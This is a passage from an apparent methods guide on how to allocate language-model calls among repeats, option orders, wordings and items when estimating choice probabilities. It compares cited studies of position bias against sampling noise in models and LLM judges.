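The running example has only two conditions, so a researcher can use both instead of sampling from them. Here are three ways to divide 100 calls to estimate the order-balanced probability, which is 0.65.

| Design | Error from order | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 calls in one order | 0.25 in every study | 0.030 or 0.049 |
| 50 calls in each order | none | 0.041 |
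| Order drawn at random for each call | varies by chance | 0.048 |

With 50 calls in each order, the variance is (0.09/50 + 0.24/50)/4 = 0.00165, all of it from sampling noise. The choice probability is 0.25 above the target in one order and 0.25 below it in the other, so the two deviations cancel when the orders are weighted equally.

With random orders, the ordering effects cancel only on average. The number of calls with x first will typically differ from 50 by about 5, and each extra call with x first raises the expected estimate by 0.005. This adds a typical error of 0.025, bringing the total to √(0.041² + 0.025²) = 0.048. Matching the precision of the balanced split would take about 138 calls with random orders.

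A researcher who has already randomized the order can recover nearly all of this loss if the records include the order of each call. Computing the share of x separately for each order, and then averaging the two shares, brings the standard error back to about 0.041.

The general formula shows how the order term fades as a study covers more of the possible orders. If there are *K* equally weighted conditions in total and the researcher draws *k* different ones, the between-condition term is

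(between/*k*) × (*K* − *k*)/(*K* − 1).

This term is zero when *k* = *K*. For a large pool of wordings, (*K* − *k*)/(*K* − 1) is close to 1, so the term is almost the same as before. The formula assumes equal weights in the target too. For the shopping assistant that sees x first 80% of the time, the order term would be zero with 80 calls that put x first and 20 that put it second.

An equal split isn't quite optimal even for the order-balanced probability, because answers vary more at a probability of 0.4 than at 0.9. Making 38 calls with x first and 62 with x second, then averaging the two shares equally, lowers the standard error from 0.0406 to 0.0395, which is too small a gain to justify the trouble.

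Some direct evidence supports dividing calls equally between the two orders. *GYROval* describes a comparison in which GPT-4 judged pairs of responses with six calls per pair. It agreed with human verdicts 60.9% of the time when all six calls used one order and 62.5% when three calls used each order. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. These gains were small but required no extra calls.

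### When a new condition costs more than a repeat

Prompt caching can make repeated calls cheaper, because the provider stores the model's processing of a prompt and charges less when the same text is sent again. The model still draws a new answer each time, so the repeats remain separate samples, which they would not be if the provider stored and returned the answer itself.

Let *a* be the extra cost of starting a new condition and *b* the cost of each call. A budget *C* then pays for *k* = *C*/(*a* + *nb*) conditions, and the variance is

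(between + within/*n*)(*a* + *nb*)/*C*.

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on *n*: between × *nb*, which grows with *n*, and within × *a*/*n*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

*n* = √((*a*/*b*) × (within/between)).

If the result is below 1, the researcher should use one call per condition.

Suppose the question comes with a long document, and each wording puts different instructions before it. A call with a new wording costs 1 cent and a repeat costs 0.2 cents, so *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2. With the same variances as before, the best *n* is √(4 × 2.64) = 3.2. For a budget of one dollar, the options are roughly these:

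| Calls per wording | Wordings | Total calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 71 | 213 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 35 | 350 | 0.048 |
| 30 | 14 | 420 | 0.070 |

Thirty repeats of each wording would produce four times as many answers as one call per wording but give a worse estimate. Anything from two to six calls per wording gives a standard error within 5% of the lowest.

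Prompt layout can change these costs. Caches generally reuse the text up to the first difference, so if the document comes first and the options last, a researcher can reorder the options without paying for the document again. A new order then costs hardly more than a repeat, and one call per order is best again. Caching also saves little when most of the cost is the model's reasoning, because the model generates new reasoning for every answer.

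### Rotations and random orders

With *m* options there are *m*! orders but only *m* rotations. For four options the rotations are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, where the letters stand for the options. Each option appears in each position exactly once, so an advantage that depends only on position cancels out. With two options, the rotations are the two possible orders.

Rotations don't balance the relative order of the options. A comes before B in three of the four rotations, and D comes before A in three. B comes directly after A in three rotations but never directly before it. If the model compares each option with the one just before it, it will compare B with A every time except when B comes first.

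Adding the four rotations of the reversed list, DCBA, fixes part of this. Each option then comes before each of the others in half of the orders. But A and B are still next to each other in six of the eight orders, and A and C never are. The Williams square described earlier balances immediate neighbours as well.

Khan, L and Misri (2026) measured how much order dependence remains after averaging over rotations in *Bits or permutations?*. They gave two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, 1,200 multiple-choice questions each and read the probabilities of the four answer letters directly, so there was no sampling noise. With one order from the forward set and one from the reversed set, the smaller model gave different answers on 42% of questions and the larger on 28%. When the probabilities were averaged over all four rotations in each set, the two sets still gave different answers on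 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger.

So rotations removed about half of the disagreement. Larger models would probably show less disagreement even without rotations, and some of these questions must have been near-ties, where a slight change in the averages changed the answer.

Stopping partway through a set of rotations leaves the options unbalanced across positions. Any two of the four rotations put each option in only two of the four positions, so part of the position effect remains. Khan and colleagues found that moving from one order to two raised accuracy by 3.5 points for the smaller model and 3.2 for the larger, while using all four raised it by 5.3 and 3.8 points over a single order.

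A three-option example shows what is left over. Suppose the shares of x in the earlier six-order example were the true choice probabilities, arranged as follows:

| Order | Probability of x | Set of rotations |
|---|---|---|
| xyz | 0.75 | first |
| yzx | 0.40 | first |
| zxy | 0.55 | first |
| xzy | 0.70 | second |
| zyx | 0.40 | second |
| yxz | 0.50 | second |

The average over all six orders is 0.55. The two sets of three rotations average 0.567 and 0.533, each within two percentage points of that figure, while a single randomly chosen order is typically off by about 14 points. Making more calls with the same three rotations won't remove the remaining error of just under two points.

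Drawing a new random order for every call avoids this leftover bias because every order is equally likely. The estimate is right on average, and the error from order shrinks as the number of calls grows. However, some options will come first more often than others by chance.

A good compromise is to draw a random order of the options, run each of its rotations once, then repeat with a new random order. Each block of rotations puts every option in every position exactly once, and drawing a new order for each block averages out the effects of which options are adjacent and which come earlier. With four options, a block takes four calls, so 100 calls allow 25 blocks.

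### Separating label from place

An ordinary swap of two labelled options changes x's letter along with its place, and telling the two effects apart takes four prompts. In the running example x keeps one label throughout, so suppose that label is A, and that x does ten points worse when its label is B:

| | x listed first | x listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x labelled A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
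| x labelled B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

In two of these prompts, the list runs B, A instead of A, B. The effect of place is 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50, and the effect of the label is 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10. An ordinary swap, which always labels the first option A, compares 0.90 with 0.30, and the gap of 0.60 is the sum of the two effects.

The ordinary swap still produces the right average. Its two prompts give x each label once and each place once, so both advantages cancel and the result is (0.90 + 0.30)/2 = 0.60, the same as the average over all four prompts. With the label fixed at A, the average is 0.65, which includes half of the label effect.

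The ordinary swap is therefore adequate for estimating a balanced probability but doesn't explain a bias well. Even the average can be wrong if the two effects aren't additive, for instance because the model behaves differently when B comes before A.

Crossing reduces precision only slightly, because every call contributes to both comparisons. With 25 calls for each of the four prompts, the standard error of the place effect is 0.084, compared with 0.077 for the mixed gap in an ordinary swap with 50 calls in each order.

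Whether labels or positions have the larger effect seems to vary by model and task. *GYROval* reports that Zheng and colleagues found labels mattered more. On MMLU, removing the letters cut a measure of GPT-3.5's imbalance between options from 5.5 to 1.0. But it also reduced accuracy by 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on another benchmark, because the researchers then had to score the text of each option instead of a letter.

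The same method extends to other features of the prompt. *GYROval* cites an experiment by Brucks and Toubia that tested every combination of five two-way features, making 32 prompts. GPT-4 chose the option in one position up to 92% of the time, and only averaging over all 32 prompts removed the bias. Estimating that average doesn't require repeating any prompt, so 320 calls could cover ten items, with one call for each of an item's 32 prompts.

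### Dividing calls among items, wordings and repeats

Messing compared three ways of dividing the same number of calls to estimate a model's accuracy on MMLU. The "naive" and "standard" strategies both used one wording, but the naive strategy asked each question three times, while the standard strategy asked each question once and so covered more questions. The third strategy ran a pilot on 30 questions, estimated the variances, and used them to decide whether to add questions, wordings or repeats. He simulated each strategy 1,000 times for every combination of model and temperature and compared the estimates with the accuracy according to the answer key.

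Differences between questions were by far the largest source of variance, so the pilot-guided strategy added questions first. After using the remaining 170 of the 200 available questions, it added wordings.

At every budget, the naive strategy's error was 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the pilot-guided strategy's. This is roughly as expected, because asking everything three times leaves a third as many questions, which alone raises the error by a factor of up to √3 ≈ 1.7. The standard strategy did well until it ran out of questions, after which its error stopped falling. At the larger budgets, the pilot-guided strategy's error was about half the standard strategy's.

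The result is good evidence against routine repeats. The halving is less general, because it depends on the pool running out at 200 questions, whereas MMLU has about 14,000. A researcher who could keep adding questions would have less reason to switch to new wordings after 200. The four wordings also had similar average accuracies, between 83.9% and 85.3%, so the error that the extra wordings removed was probably small in absolute terms.

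In Messing's safety data, where models judge whether responses are safe, the benefit of extra calls diminishes quickly. Using three wordings and three judges without repeats would take nine calls per response instead of one and cut the standard error by 49%. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would take 120 calls per response and cut it by only about another 5%.

When a question gets only a few calls, wordings and orders compete for them. Feng and colleagues compared two ways to spend four calls on one question: two wordings in both orders, or four wordings with two in each order. Both cancel the order effect that all the wordings share. For a large pool of wordings, the variance from wording and order is

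two wordings: wording/2

four wordings: wording/4 + interaction/4,

where "wording" is the variance between wordings after averaging over orders, and "interaction" measures how much the ordering effect changes from one wording to another. Four wordings are better if the wording variance is larger than the interaction.

In one experiment, the number of wordings made little difference. Two wordings did very slightly better on 100 development questions, while four had slightly less error on 200 new questions (0.0906 against 0.0939). Neither difference was clearly larger than noise.

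### When repeats beat new items

The rule of one call per condition applies to averages of answers. It can fail for estimates of squared quantities, such as the average size of an ordering effect regardless of its direction.

Suppose the true gap between orders is close to zero on most items. Doubling the calls per order halves the sampling variance of each observed gap, which cuts the variance of the corrected squared gap to about a quarter. With a fixed budget, it also halves the number of items, which doubles the variance of their average. Together, these effects cut the variance of the average by about half, so more calls per order are better than more items here.

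Feng and colleagues found this pattern when estimating which of the two four-call designs has the smaller squared error. That comparison depends on products of choice probabilities, which behave like squares. They simulated a benchmark of 128 questions, each with six wordings in two orders, and used 1,536 calls in every study. The table shows how often a study led to the wrong choice of design.

| Questions | Calls per condition | Wrong choice, similar questions | Wrong choice, varied questions |
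|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 26% | 19% |
| 64 | 2 | 19% | 12% |
| 32 | 4 | 11% | 8% |
| 16 | 8 | 6% | 9% |
| 8 | 16 | 2% | 13% |

When the questions were similar, concentrating all the calls on eight of them was best. When the better design differed from question to question, the best choice was 32 questions with four calls per condition, because a smaller sample of questions could be unrepresentative. These simulations use invented probabilities, so the best numbers won't apply to a real benchmark, but they show that measuring the size of ordering effects requires a different design from only averaging them out.

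### Pilot studies

The best division depends on variances that the researcher doesn't know at the start but can estimate with a pilot. For a new question, 30 randomly chosen conditions with two calls each would be a reasonable pilot. Half the rate at which the paired answers disagree estimates the within-condition variance, and the corrected variance of the 30 shares estimates the between-condition variance. The researcher can then put both into the formula for *n*. Estimates from 60 calls will be rough, but a rough value of *n* is usually enough because the standard error changes slowly near the optimum.

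Messing recommends that the pilot vary whatever will vary in actual use, including the judges if models do the scoring. In his simulations, pilots reliably showed which design change would help most. But a pilot can't measure the effect of a wording or judge that it leaves out, so he treats the result as a diagnosis rather than a mechanical rule.

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, run the pilot with a cheaper model on 100 random variants of a benchmark's prompts, which differ in features such as paraphrasing and answer labels. Then they draw many smaller sets from the 100 and find the smallest size at which 95% of the sets have an average score within one percentage point of the average for all 100. The variance of the scores has to meet the same standard. In the main study, they test every model on that number of variants.

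In tests by Lior and colleagues, a smaller Llama model gave a safe upper bound on the number of variants a larger one needed. But models differed in how many variants they needed on the same benchmark, so a small model from another family may be a poor guide.

Their method also tends to underestimate the number of variants needed when that number is large. The smaller sets are drawn from the same 100 variants as the average they are compared with, so the difference must shrink to zero as the set size approaches 100. At 50 variants, the difference is already about 30% smaller than it would be with an unlimited pool.

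### Stopping early

A researcher can also decide on the number of calls while collecting the answers. *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking* (Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this when a model picks the better of two candidates.

They call a model repetition consistent on a pair in a given order if it picks the same winner in all *n* calls. It is permutation consistent if it is repetition consistent in both orders, with the same winner. They want to reproduce the majority verdict of 24 calls, 12 in each order. They chose 24 because accuracy stopped improving with more calls.

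The method relies on the observation that, for nearly every pair, the model is repetition consistent in at least one of the two orders. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that this happens when the model's preference and its position bias favour the same candidate. If the model prefers candidate a and also favours whichever candidate comes first, it will pick a every time a comes first. When a comes second, the two tendencies conflict and the answers may vary.

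They tested this on three unnamed models, with one set of document pairs and four sets of paired responses. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which neither order was consistent over 12 calls.

| Model | MSMarco (documents) | Emerton-DPO | Orca-DPO | Py-DPO | Truthy-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.97% | 6.3% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Model 2 | 0.69% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
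| Model 3 | 4.5% | 1.4% | 0.87% | 0.7% | 0.76% |

The researcher therefore asks once in each order and stops if both answers name the same winner. If the answers differ, the researcher asks once more in each order, and repeats this until one candidate is ahead or the total reaches 24 calls. Suppose the model always picks a when a comes first. The count then stays tied only as long as the model always picks b when b comes first. Once the model picks a in that order, a is ahead and b can never overtake it, so further calls would not change the verdict.

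This rule matched the accuracy of the 24-call majority with 81% fewer calls on average. It used from 3.1 calls per pair for Model 2 on documents to 9.4 for Model 3 on responses. Model 3 often favoured the first response so strongly that the two orders kept giving opposite results.

A variant stops sooner on pairs that seem likely to stay tied. It asks the model to state its confidence in each answer and uses this to predict *g*, the gap between the two candidates' overall probabilities. It then allows at most 12(1 − *g*) + 1 rounds of two calls, so a predicted gap of 0.5 allows seven rounds. Fitting the prediction required the full 24 calls on 10% of the pairs. Even including these, the variant saved 87% of calls, with slightly lower accuracy.

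The number of calls saved depends on the settings. Vardasbi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which pushes most choice probabilities close to 0 or 1 and makes repetition consistency much easier to reach. In the running example at temperature 1, there is about a 72% chance that neither order would be consistent over 12 calls. The stopping rule would use 4.8 calls on average and choose x 86% of the time, compared with 94% for the 24-call majority. That trade-off may still be worthwhile if the goal is a verdict.

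The rule biases estimates of a probability because whether it stops depends on the answers. In each round, the model picks x in both orders with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, picks y in both with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and gives a split with probability 0.58. The rule always stops just after a unanimous round. If it stops after round *j*, the observed share of x is 0.5 plus or minus 1/(2*j*), which is 0 or 1 in the first round. The average share at stopping is about 0.72, although the order-balanced probability is 0.65. Averaging over more items of this kind would not reduce this bias.

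Pooling all the calls from many runs on the same item would give 0.65 again, because long runs with many splits then count for more. Pooling across different items, though, gives the most weight to those on which the two orders keep producing different answers. It is simpler to use the stopping rule for the verdicts and only the first round for the probabilities. Every item then contributes one call in each order, and the average of those two answers has the right expected value, here 0.36 × 1 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.65.

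## When do ordering effects outweigh sampling noise?

Whether to use extra calls for repeats or for new orders depends on which source of error is larger, and this varies greatly between models. Several studies have measured both on the same questions by resending some prompts unchanged and others with the options rearranged. Some models give almost the same answers every time a prompt is repeated but depend heavily on option order, while others vary so much on identical prompts that reordering adds little variation.

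### Eight repeats against eight orders

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng et al., 2026) compared 20 models on 1,700 exam questions. Six were ordinary language models, and fourteen were Jev-style models, which choose between options without writing any text. Given a question and a list of possible answers, a Jev-style model returns a probability for each answer. Two of the fourteen were versions of Jev itself, a commercial model from TypeSafe, which has not published its architecture. The other twelve were imitations built from open language models. Some of these have an extra component that scores the options, while others read the options' probabilities off an existing model. The imitations choose the option with the highest probability, so there is no random draw.

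Each model answered every question eight times in the original order and also in eight arrangements: the original, its reverse and six random ones. Every option kept its label when it moved, so the changes came from order, not a new label. The main measure, the loss of initial successes, was the share of questions answered correctly on the first request that the model then got wrong at least once in the next seven.

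Jev 1.13 lost 9.2% of its initial successes under repetition and 27.0% under reordering. For Jev 1.14, the figures were 8.8% and 27.8%. Repetition alone therefore accounts for only about a third of the losses under reordering. GLM-5.3-Flash, a language model, lost 42.1% of its initial successes under repetition and only 5.9 percentage points more under reordering, so most of its instability was sampling noise. A researcher who ran only the reordered prompts would wrongly conclude that GLM-5.3-Flash was much more sensitive to order than Jev.

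But eight calls per question can hide an ordering effect if the model is noisy. Suppose a model picks x with probability 0.7 in one order and 0.3 in the other. Eight calls in one order will include both answers 94% of the time, and four calls in each order will do so 99.6% of the time. The 40-point ordering effect adds only about 5 points to the share of questions with a changed answer, because sampling noise alone changes the answer on nearly all of them. With three calls, the same effect would add 16 points.

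Song and colleagues also ran the comparison with three calls. Reordering raised the share of changed answers by 0.6 to 6.6 points across the six language models, compared with 18.5 to 21.7 points for Jev. So the language models' ordering effects seem modest on average, even when repetition gives them more chances to appear.

When the options were reversed, almost a quarter of Jev 1.14's answers changed, but its accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. It lost 113 correct answers, gained 120, and switched from one wrong answer to another on 176 more questions.

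### Three smaller comparisons

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* compared pairs of repeated calls with pairs of reordered calls for three closed models on 535 MMLU questions. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer on 1.7% of questions when the prompt was repeated and 1.6% when the options were reordered. The corresponding rates were 6.2% and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 16.8% and 21.0% for GPT-6 Luna. The difference was clearly larger than chance only for GPT-6 Luna.

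A small difference between these rates can come from a sizeable ordering effect, because the difference measures the square of the effect. If two leading options account for most of the changes, GPT-6 Luna's difference of 4.2 points corresponds to an ordering effect of about 20 points on every question, or to much larger effects on a few questions. For GPT-5.6 Terra, 535 questions are probably too few to rule out a true difference of two points, which would correspond to an effect of 14 points. The result is good evidence that repeats matter for these models, but weaker evidence that order doesn't matter.

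In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) tested Jev 1.13 on research tasks. In one, it compared two survey respondents' explanations of how interest rates move and picked the more knowledgeable one. In another, it picked the more uncertain of two predictions about the US debt ceiling. When they sent 493 requests again without changes, the winner changed in 1.4% of cases. Reversing the order of the two statements changed the winner in 8.8% of the interest-rate pairs and 8.5% of the debt-ceiling pairs.

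The small number of repeats doesn't explain the gap. Seven changes in 493 repeats give a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 2.9%, far below 8.5%. Since Jev almost always makes the same choice when a comparison is repeated, order seems to have fully determined the winner for about 7% of the pairs.

The third comparison covers language models that judge which of two replies is better. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 such judges at temperature 0 and ran 17 of them three to five times per item in each consistency study. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but it also had the strongest position bias, at 0.192.

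Test-retest reliability and position bias are on different scales. Test-retest reliability is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If chance disagreement is between one half and two thirds, an alpha of 0.992 means two runs disagreed on about 0.5% of items. Position bias is the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the reply in position A. The figure most comparable to the 0.5% is the share of items on which reversing the replies changed the verdict. For Qwen 3 8B, this was 18.9% on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and 36.7% on the harder JudgeBench.

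The position-bias figure of 19.2 points is doubtful. A judge that picks the same reply in both orders chooses each position once, so only changed verdicts can move the share for position A away from 50%. With no ties, changes on 18.9% of items could move that share by at most 9.5 points. MT-Bench allows ties, and if the calculation counts a tie as a verdict against position A, frequent ties would look like position bias. The flip rate avoids this problem and is enough to show that order affected verdicts far more than repetition did.

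### Why repeatable answers can depend on order

A model can make the same choice in nearly every sample from one order whether ordering has no effect or an overwhelming one, as in the running example at a temperature near zero.

Ordering effects clearly outweigh sampling noise in the imitations of Jev. Across eight identical requests, they gave the same answer every time on 91.9% to 100% of questions and lost at most 1.3% of their initial successes. When the options were reordered, they lost between 23.2% and 64.2%. AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1 never changed an answer under repetition but lost 23.2% of its initial successes under reordering. Always taking the most probable option works like a temperature of 0, which helps explain the stability under repetition.

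A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. When sent each question eight times in identical form, Jev gave the same wrong answer every time on 37.5% to 39.3% of all questions.

An even starker case comes from Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its risk, at temperature 1. In 170 of the menus, the two portfolios were identical. A model with no position or label bias should pick A half the time and B half the time. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite put practically all their choices on one label in each menu, and so did GPT-4o, with slightly less consistency. Their answers were almost perfectly repeatable on questions where there was nothing to prefer. (A always came first, so this test can't distinguish a preference for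 the letter from a preference for the position.)

Low repeatability doesn't rule out an ordering effect either. It only makes the effect harder to see.

### Near-ties

The identical portfolios are an extreme case of a general pattern: order matters most when the options are close. Buchanan and Foster use a model of choice that explains why. The log-odds of picking an option, which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, is the sum of a part that depends on content and a part that depends on position. If *d* is the advantage of x due to its content and *a* is the advantage of coming first, then

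log(p1/(1 − p1)) = *d* + *a*

log(p2/(1 − p2)) = *d* − *a*.

In the running example, *d* is about 0.9 and *a* is about 1.3. The next table keeps *a* at 1.3 and varies *d*. The last column gives the number of calls in one order at which order causes as much error as sampling noise, calculated with the earlier crossover formula.

| Content advantage *d* | Probability of x without position bias | x first | x second | Ordering effect | Calls until the errors are equal |
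|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | about 100 |

The same advantage for the first position shifts the choice probability by 57 percentage points when the options are tied and by 2 when one is much better. Sampling noise also falls as the choice becomes clearer, but the error from order falls faster. So when options are nearly tied, ordering effects are larger and outweigh sampling noise after fewer samples.

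Denney and DiGiuseppe's data fit this well. They grouped 27,367 interest-rate pairs by the probability that Jev gave to its chosen answer:

| Probability of the chosen answer | Pairs | Winner changed after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5,537 | 36.6% |
| 0.50–0.70 | 2,984 | 11.5% |
| 0.70–0.85 | 2,881 | 1.4% |
| 0.85–0.95 | 3,862 | 0.03% |
| Above 0.95 | 12,103 | 0% |

A chosen answer can have a probability below 0.50 because Jev could also call the pair equal. The lowest group contains a fifth of the pairs but about 84% of the changes. This helps explain why the changes had little effect on the final ranking of respondents, since swapping two nearly equal answers barely moves either of them. Scores based on the two orders had a correlation of 0.982.

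The pattern also holds for factual questions. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, reading the probabilities directly. It compared random pairs of questions, one whose answer changed under reordering and one whose answer stayed the same. In about 85% of pairs, the question whose answer changed had the smaller gap between its two leading options in the original order. Part of this could be circular, because the answer in the original order also helps determine whether the answer changed. Leaving that answer out when determining whether the answer changed lowered the figure only slightly, from 87% to 82% on benchmarks with at least three options.

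One of the paper's examples is an easy question about what kind of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini correctly answered "heat" when that was option A. When "heat" moved to B, C or D, it still got 32% to 44% of the probability, but the rest went to whichever option had moved to A, including "solar" and "light". The researchers took the most probable letter as the answer, so the model was wrong every time "heat" wasn't option A, even when A led by only 12 points.

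Testing other orders only where the leading options look close in one order often works, but it fails when the position advantage *a* is strong. In one order, the log-odds are *d* + *a*, so a large *a* makes a tie look like a confident choice. This happened with the identical portfolios, where the probabilities were close to 0 and 1 although the true difference *d* was zero. Averaging the log-odds over both orders cancels *a* and leaves *d*, which is a much safer measure of how close the options are.

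Buchanan and Foster give two different accounts of how similar portfolios must be for position to matter. They say in one place that the bias appears only when the portfolios are exactly the same, and in another that it appears when they are nearly identical. Every model preferred the better portfolio whenever one had both a higher return and lower risk, but this result can't settle which account is right because the scores use log-odds averaged over both orders.

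Their estimates suggest that the bias could also affect choices between unequal portfolios. For Qwen 3 14B, the position advantage between identical portfolios is about as strong as the effect of an extra 12 percentage points of expected return. For Gemma 2 9B, it is closer to 2 points. This conversion is rough, and the advantage may shrink when the portfolios differ. If it doesn't, order would often decide between portfolios that an investor would not consider close.

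### Accuracy, difficulty and the choice of model

Models that are more accurate on a benchmark usually have smaller ordering effects on it. Across the model-benchmark pairs in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, the rank correlation between accuracy and the share of questions whose answer changed was −0.95.

Part of the correlation between accuracy and answer changes follows from arithmetic. If a model's answer to a question changes, it must be wrong in at least one order, so a model with 95% accuracy over four orders can change its answer on at most 20% of questions. With four options, this limit has no effect at 75% accuracy or lower, but the correlation in that range was still −0.88. Uncertainty about the answer is a plausible explanation, although the paper doesn't establish that it causes the changes.

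In principle, order should matter most at middling accuracy, because a model confident in a wrong answer should be no more likely to switch than one confident in the right answer. But models' leading options also tended to be close in probability on questions they got wrong in every order, though not as close as on questions where their answers changed. Low accuracy therefore usually indicates uncertainty rather than confident error.

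The judges that Norman and colleagues studied followed the same pattern on JudgeBench, where each pair has an objectively correct verdict. Reversing the order of the replies changed 2.2% of verdicts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were both right about 96% of the time. It changed 38.0% of verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, which was right 68% of the time.

Accuracy doesn't fully explain how often a model's verdicts change when the replies are reversed. On MT-Bench, GPT-oss 120B and MiniMax M2.7 both agreed with human verdicts about 83% of the time, but reversing the replies changed 5.2% of verdicts for GPT-oss and 18.1% for MiniMax. Model size and reputation aren't reliable guides either. GPT-5.4 changed 11.4% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, while the older GPT-4.1 changed 7.8%.

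Harder questions have larger ordering effects within a single model too. On ten-option questions in the study by Song and colleagues, AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1 lost 18.2% of its initial successes on easy questions and 44.9% on hard ones. Since this model never changed its answer when a question was simply repeated, order must account for the whole increase. Jev's loss rose from 15.7–20.1% on easy questions to 50.0–53.4% on hard ones, but some of that may be sampling noise.

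Reordering appears to change more answers when the list of options is longer. On legal questions, the share of answers that AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1 changed under reordering rose from 14.4% with four options to 55.2% with 32. However, the longer lists belonged to different questions, and for Jev the rate showed no steady trend from four to ten options. Adding options probably increases the chance that two of them are close, but these data can't isolate that effect.

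The direction of an ordering effect is harder to predict than its size. TypeSafe reports that Jev favors the first option. In Denney and DiGiuseppe's interest-rate comparisons, Jev favored the second. In their debt-ceiling comparisons, it favored neither position much overall, even though changing the order changed the winner in nearly the same share of comparisons as for interest rates. A correction based on one task may therefore make estimates on another task worse.

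### The studies side by side

The rates in this table are comparable within a row but not between rows, because more calls give an answer more chances to change. The row for Song and colleagues counts only initial successes that were lost, while the other rows count all changed answers.

| Study | Model | Task | Calls compared | Repeat rate | Reordering rate | Separates the two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
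| Song and colleagues | Jev 1.13 | Exam questions | 8 | 9.2% | 27.0% | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1 | Exam questions | 8 | 0% | 23.2% | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Exam questions | 8 | 32.3% | 35.9% | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash | Exam questions | 8 | 42.1% | 48.0% | Yes |
| *One Bias Score, Two Factors* | GPT-6.1 Sol | MMLU | 2 | 1.7% | 1.6% | Yes |
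| *One Bias Score, Two Factors* | GPT-5.6 Terra | MMLU | 2 | 6.2% | 6.7% | Yes |
| *One Bias Score, Two Factors* | GPT-6 Luna | MMLU | 2 | 16.8% | 21.0% | Yes |
| Norman and colleagues | Qwen 3 8B | Judging replies (MT-Bench) | 5 runs per item | about 0.5% | 18.9% | Yes |
| Denney and DiGiuseppe | Jev 1.13 | Comparing survey answers | 2 | 1.4% | 8.8% | Yes |
| Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares | System-1 models | Cybersecurity questions | 4 | 9.2% | 37.4% | Yes |
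| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini | Judging replies | 50, in random order | 13.3% combined | 13.3% combined | No |
| Han | Safety-trained Qwen3.8-27B | Questions about social groups | 1 per order | not measured | 7.8% | No |
| *Who Judges Matters* | Panel of judges | Judging replies | 1 per order | not measured | 55.4% | No |

The designs in the last three rows can't separate sampling noise from ordering effects. Han's temperature of 0 and the panel's rate above 50% still point to ordering effects, but the flip rate in the Coin Flip Judge study could come from either source.

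The systems that depended most on order in these comparisons either had no sampling step or ran at temperature 0. Repetition caused most of the changes in the six language models tested by Song and colleagues, all of which ran with a low level of reasoning. Sampled reasoning can differ from call to call, which adds noise, and it might also weaken the effect of position. But these models differ from Jev in many other ways, and no study here measures both rates with reasoning on and off.

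### When sampling noise is the larger problem

The repeat and swap disagreement rates give a quick estimate of where the crossover lies. Let *R* be the average repeat disagreement and *S* the swap disagreement, both measured with two calls. With two orders, order becomes the larger source of error for a single question after about

2*R*/(*S* − *R*)

calls in one order. In the running example this is 2 × 0.33/0.25 = 2.64, as before. For Jev on the interest-rate pairs, it is 2 × 0.014/0.074 = 0.4, so order is the larger source from the first call. For GPT-6 Luna on MMLU, which had four orders, the multiplier is 4/3 instead of 2, and the crossover comes after about five calls. For GPT-6.1 Sol, there was no measurable ordering effect, so the formula gives no crossover.

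Sampling noise is the larger problem when a model gives varied answers to identical prompts and the researcher makes only a few calls. With GPT-6 Luna, noise is the greater concern for someone who asks each question once or twice and wants to know the model's choice on a particular question, but ordering effects are the greater concern for someone who makes 50 calls in the same order.

When a question is clear-cut, it also takes more calls before the ordering error is as large as the sampling error. In the earlier table, it takes 14 calls when x has a 95% chance of being chosen without position bias. Both errors are small by then, so which is larger rarely matters unless the researcher needs a precise estimate of a rare choice.

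Ordering effects on individual items can cancel in an average over many items. Reversing the statements changed the winner in 8.5% of the debt-ceiling comparisons but moved the average probability of the first-listed statement by only 0.3 percentage points. Using a single fixed order would therefore cause little error in the overall average for those comparisons.

Sampling noise is also the only error left when a study covers every order equally, or when the goal is to predict the answers to one fixed prompt, as in the complaint-sorting example.

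## Does averaging over orders recover what the model prefers?

A researcher who samples both orders equally can estimate the order-balanced probability as precisely as the number of samples allows. But even a precise average can describe a preference poorly, because models that behave very differently can have the same average.

### What an average of 0.5 can mean

Each model in this table picks x half the time when the two orders get equal weight.

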